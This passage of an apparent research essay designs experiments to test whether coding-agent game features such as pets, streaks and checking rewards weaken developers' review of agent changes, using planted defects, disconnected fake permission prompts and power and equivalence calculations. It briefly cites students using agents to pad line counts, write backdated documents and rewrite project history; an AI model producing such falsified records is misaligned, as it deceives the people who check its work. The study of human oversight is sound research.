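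The model leaves out developers' own reasons for catching real defects. Many would mind if a defect harmed a customer, and they would have to repair it. If real silent defects are as common as tests and a developer minds missing one as much as failing a test, the gain nearly doubles. The model also leaves out false alarms. If every test contained a defect, a user could pass them all by rejecting every change without reading it. Some tests therefore have to be sound changes that users lose points for rejecting, much like the popular posts among Stack Overflow's tests.

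### Planting errors in an agent's work

Unlike an X-ray picture of a gun, a planted defect in code can do harm until someone removes it. Its removal can't depend on the reviewer finding it, because the reviewer may miss it. A company could show the planted change in a separate copy of the project that can't be merged into the shared code, and reveal the answer as soon as the reviewer decides. Defects that the company has already found and fixed would work well because they are realistic. The web shop, for instance, could show new reviewers the old export that left out 212 customers.

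Permission prompts are easier to fake. The agent's software could display a request to delete the table of orders with no command attached, so approving it would do nothing. The software would have to disconnect the prompt from any real command before showing it, or a fault in the test could delete the table.

Tests should never include working security holes, real passwords or commands that can reach live systems. Planted defects also should not go into shared code, even for an hour, because another developer's agent might copy them into other files before anyone removes them.

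Developers would have clues that airport screeners lack. They know what they asked the agent to do, so an unrelated planted change would stand out. The author's name or the date on a file could also reveal that a change is a test. Tests would be easier to disguise when developers review changes that colleagues requested.

The kind of error also matters. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searching for tools found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns. If most planted defects were reversed plus and minus signs, reviewers might get very good at finding those and still overlook missing customers.

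Reviewers could also give each diff to a second agent and submit whatever it found. That would defeat the purpose of a game meant to maintain people's skills, but it might suit a company that only wanted fewer defects, provided the second agent found real defects too.

Prompt feedback may produce much of the improvement in checking, even without points. It may be why participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent defects in the second half of the session. Ranking developers would add competition, but the rankings would depend a lot on luck. A developer who reviews 20 changes a day, one of them a test, takes about 20 tests a month. If one developer catches 60% of planted defects and another catches 50%, the weaker reviewer will match or beat the stronger one in about a third of months. A team score would depend less on luck, but it would give each member less reason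 to read each diff carefully.

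## How to test a game feature's effect on supervision

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds a pet, streak or badge to a coding agent and measures how well people check its work. In the closest experiment, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and showed them all a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Some people got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" A browser extension recorded which other pages people opened.

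The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people looked anything up. Checking was largely a personal habit, with 82 people opening other websites for all six questions and 63 for none. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. When the chatbot was right, the increase was nearly as large but just short of statistical significance. The warm style may therefore have made people more inclined to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A trial that recorded only whether developers opened the diff could miss an effect like this.

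Two other studies come close. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) compared companion chatbots that had no avatar, a ready-made animal avatar, or an avatar that an AI drew from the user's description. Codex users can make their own pets in much the same way, but the people in this study had no code to review. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), a registered trial led from Clemson University, tests whether penalties for wrong answers change how much people rely on an AI's advice when counting objects in pictures. The registry still listed it as ongoing in mid-September.

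### Five versions of one agent

A direct trial could randomly assign developers to five versions of the same coding agent.

| Group | What the researchers add | Comparison group | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | Nothing | None | None |
| Plain badge | The words "running," "waiting" or "ready for review" | No feature | Status information |
| Status pet | A character that shows the same three states | Plain badge | The character |
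| Usage streak | A count of consecutive days of extra agent use | No feature | A usage reward |
| Checking reward | Points for catching planted defects, minus points for false alarms | No feature | A reward for checking |

All participants need the same model, tasks, defects and permission rules. Companies update their agents often, so the researchers would have to freeze one version for the whole trial, or replay recorded work so that everyone reviews identical changes. The status cards that Long and colleagues designed would be too informative to serve as the plain badge, because they also list the files an agent has touched and summarize its activity.

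Suppose participants spend 30 minutes with the agent every weekday for six weeks. Each day they complete three assigned tasks and can take more from a queue if time remains. One of the 15 assigned tasks each week contains a silent defect, so each person gets six during the trial. Nearly all the others are correct, because people who expect defects will look harder than they would at work. Twice during the trial, the agent also asks to run a dangerous command, but approving the request runs nothing.

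The extra tasks are included because of the streak group, whose streak counts the days on which they finish at least one. A participant can make time for an extra task by hurrying through the review of the assigned ones. If everyone had to do exactly the same work, the streak would not create this tradeoff.

Participants might also keep the streak going with trivial requests. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of a workplace target for AI use, found that 12% of the employees who used the AI submitted exactly the required 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. When the company lowered the target, the share of low-quality queries fell from 31% to 18%. Researchers should therefore record what the extra tasks were.

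The trial could test the checking reward by telling all five groups each Friday which of their solutions had failed, but giving points to only one group. Otherwise it couldn't separate the effect of the points from the effect of the feedback. But weekly results may make everyone more careful than usual. The points should also depend on records that participants can't edit. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), which describes students who used agents to pad a required line count, warns that an agent can also write backdated documents and rewrite a project's history.

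### What to measure

The main outcome should be the share of silent defects that people catch. This follows earlier automation research. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have often measured complacency as failing to detect an error or detecting it very slowly. The trial should also record how often people refuse the dangerous requests, how often they object to correct changes or harmless requests, and how long they spend on each task.

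Users' confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' average confidence in the first round was 4.30 out of 5 when they had resolved a silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. A cheerful virtual pet could raise confidence in both cases without changing how many defects people caught.

Activity is also a poor measure of supervision. Dissanayake and colleagues found that typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish the defects people resolved from those they missed. Eye tracking gave contradictory results. Overall, participants' eyes came to rest on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect, but the pattern reversed among those who resolved one defect and missed the other.

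A company that measures only how much users look at an agent's work could wrongly conclude that a game feature improves supervision. In *Spot'Em*, an experiment with automated driving, Wintersberger, Rathmayr and Lingler (2023) tested a game in which drivers helped the car by pointing at other vehicles. With the game, the 20 participants looked more intensively at the vehicles ahead and braked harder, but they were not measurably better at intervening in critical situations.

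Approval counts are ambiguous because the same click can accompany very different behavior. For example, a log would show quick approvals from two developers interviewed for *Waypoint*. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. The other said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

### How many people the trial needs

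The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. Suppose the catch rate is 39% without a game feature, as in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 29%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists. If all the tasks are independent, the number of defective tasks needed in each group is

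(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.39 × 0.61 + 0.29 × 0.71) / (0.39 − 0.29)² ≈ 348.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle part of the formula measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last part is the square of the difference. Halving the difference therefore requires about four times as many tasks.

However, one person's six tasks are not independent, because someone who catches one defect is more likely to catch the next. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, researchers have to multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs about 696 defective tasks, or 116 people, for a total of 580 people. With a correlation of 0.4, each group would need 174 people.

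Giving each person more defects helps less than one might expect.

| Silent defects per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 348 |
| 2 | 209 |
| 6 | 116 |
| 12 | 93 |
| 24 | 82 |

Increasing the number of defects from six to 12 would reduce the required sample by only 23 people per group. It would also mean making the trial twice as long or defects twice as common, and more common defects would make people more likely to expect them.

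Such a trial would be expensive. Some developers in Park and colleagues' study received $120 for 90 minutes, or $80 an hour. At that rate, 15 hours would cost $1,200 per person and nearly $700,000 for all 580.

Even 580 people may be too few. The design involves four comparisons, and if each has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one could approach 20%. Dividing the 5% among the four comparisons raises the requirement to 165 people per group. The catch rate may also start below 39%, because silent defects would make up only one in 15 tasks here, compared with a third in the original study.

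The choice of defects also matters, because a defect that nearly everyone misses with or without the game feature shows little about whether the feature lowers the catch rate. The pilot by Dissanayake and colleagues did not reveal how widely their defects would differ in difficulty. A larger pilot could help researchers choose defects that some people catch and others miss.

The trial could detect only large changes in how often people refuse the dangerous requests. If 13.6% of people refuse them without a game feature, as in Anthropic's experiment, the trial could detect a fall to about 5% or a rise to about 25% with two requests per person.

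The effect of a pet may be too small for this trial to detect. In the rough calculation above, a character reduced checking by 3.5 percentage points through its effect on trust. Detecting a change that small would take about 1,000 people per group. A trial with 116 could easily miss it, and the researchers might then wrongly report that the pet was harmless.

### Showing that a feature makes no difference

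A sta­tistically insignificant difference does not show that a game feature has no effect. Suppose reviewers catch 39% of the silent defects with a plain badge and 38% with a pet. With 116 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) would run from a fall of about seven percentage points to a rise of about five. The difference would not be statistically significant, but a fall of seven points could matter a great deal.

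Researchers need an equivalence test to support the claim that game features make no meaningful difference to supervision. They choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and test whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of that size. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin.

If the true difference is zero, a trial would need about 544 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points, and about 136 for equivalence within ten. The smaller trial could therefore detect substantial harm from a pet, but it couldn't show equivalence within five points. Its interval would be about 12 points wide, and the range from a five-point fall to a five-point rise is only ten.

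Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, a team with the interval above could pick a margin of eight points and declare the pet harmless. The right margin depends on how much harm a missed defect could do.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, planned a five-day trial of personalized chatbots in a similar way, setting the smallest effect of interest at 0.30 standard deviations before it started. At the end, they tested whether people would accept an AI's impossible suggestions for using a household object. The 992 participants who completed the study accepted about as many after using a personalized chatbot as after using an ordinary one, with differences of 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations for the two kinds of personalization. Based on the published figures, the upper ends of the 90% intervals were about 0.2, so both results would have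 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30.

### Novelty and choice

The same trial shows why a single session would be too short. After the first day, people with either kind of personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Over the five days, everyone became more willing to take advice, and willingness rose faster in one of the personalized groups, which narrowed the gap. Researchers who stopped after one day might have concluded that personalization makes people resist advice.

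People in all three groups also came to see their chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it. Without the ordinary chatbot for comparison, Akbulut and colleagues could have mistaken the effects of familiarity for those of personalization. The same mistake is possible in a trial of pets, since developers who get used to an agent over six weeks may trust it more with or without a pet.

Six weeks is a guess at how long a pet's novelty lasts. Researchers should compare the effect in the first two weeks with the effect in the last two, and extend the trial if the effect is still changing. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, almost 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out within five days, so a six-week trial would have to recruit extra people. Researchers should also follow up users who switch the pet off and count them in their original group. Otherwise, if the most irritated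 users left the pet group, the pet would look better than it was.

Comparing existing Codex users who have a pet with those who don't would be much cheaper but misleading, because users choose whether to have one and their opinions of it differ sharply. Typing "/pet" summons the pet and typing it again dismisses it, according to the technology site NoypiGeeks. In *Codex users debate the new Pet feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person asked why highly paid engineers were working on pets while Codex still had serious problems. Another called the pet a new employee's first-week project and was surprised that so many people loved it.

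People who use the pets may differ in skill from people who don't. Suppose 60% of pet users were beginners and 40% were advanced programmers. At the catch rates that Dissanayake and colleagues found for these groups, 17% and 57%, pet users would catch 33% of silent defects. If the proportions were reversed among people without pets, that group would catch 41%. The pet would appear to lower the catch rate by eight percentage points even if it had no effect.

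Random assignment solves this problem, but it also gives pets to people who would never have chosen one. To account for this, researchers can ask everyone beforehand whether they would like a pet, then assign the pets at random regardless. They can estimate the effect separately for those who wanted a pet, who are the most likely to keep one.

### A staggered rollout

A trial with assigned tasks leaves out much of real supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing agents as early as configuration and keep adapting their methods. Because the trial holds the permission rules constant, it also can't show whether a pet leads people to turn on auto-approval.

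A company with 24 teams, for example, could study this with a staggered rollout, switching on the pet for four more teams each month in random order. In the third month, 12 teams would have a pet and 12 would still be waiting, all using the same version of the agent. GitHub's removal of its streak counters did not allow this kind of comparison. To measure the catch rate, the company could mix planted defects into the review queue, with the precautions described earlier.

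The results would be less precise than you would expect from the number of employees, because people on one team share habits and a manager. Because developers also review code for other teams, the company should count each review under the version of the agent that the reviewer uses. It should also accept that colleagues will talk about the pets.

Employees may not feel free to decline to take part in a test. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students using coding agents, dealt with a similar problem by offering another assignment that took about as long and earned the same extra credit. An employer could let people opt out without telling their managers who had done so, and keep individual catch rates out of performance reviews. It should also tell staff beforehand that the queue will contain planted defects, without saying which changes contain them. Akbulut and colleagues told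 their participants afterward which group they had been in, let them ask for their data to be deleted, and paid everyone the full performance bonus.

Customers who rely on the software haven't agreed to take part in the test. A company that suspects that streaks weaken review shouldn't test them on software that controls a medical pump. On software where errors would do less harm, it should keep its usual safeguards and decide beforehand how large a fall in the share of errors users catch would end the trial.

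### What would count against each view

Suppose the researchers set a margin of five percentage points. The next table lists four possible results for one feature and the views each result would count against.

| 90% interval for the change in catch rate | Counts against |
|---|---|
| A fall of 18 points to a fall of 6 | "No difference that matters" and "can strengthen" |
| A fall of 3 points to a rise of 3 | "Weaken" and "can strengthen" |
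| A rise of 6 points to a rise of 18 | "Weaken" and "no difference that matters" |
| A fall of 6 points to a rise of 6 | None of them |

A result for one feature wouldn't settle the question for the others. If the pet and the badge proved equivalent, that would be evidence against the worry about characters but not the worry about streaks. If people in the streak group did many more extra tasks and still caught as many defects as everyone else, that would be evidence against the claim that usage rewards crowd out checking.

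A higher catch rate alone would not show that game features can strengthen supervision. If the reward for checking also raised false alarms, people might only be objecting more readily. A badge or pet that brought people back to a waiting agent sooner would strengthen supervision only if it also led them to refuse more of the agent's dangerous requests or catch more defects.
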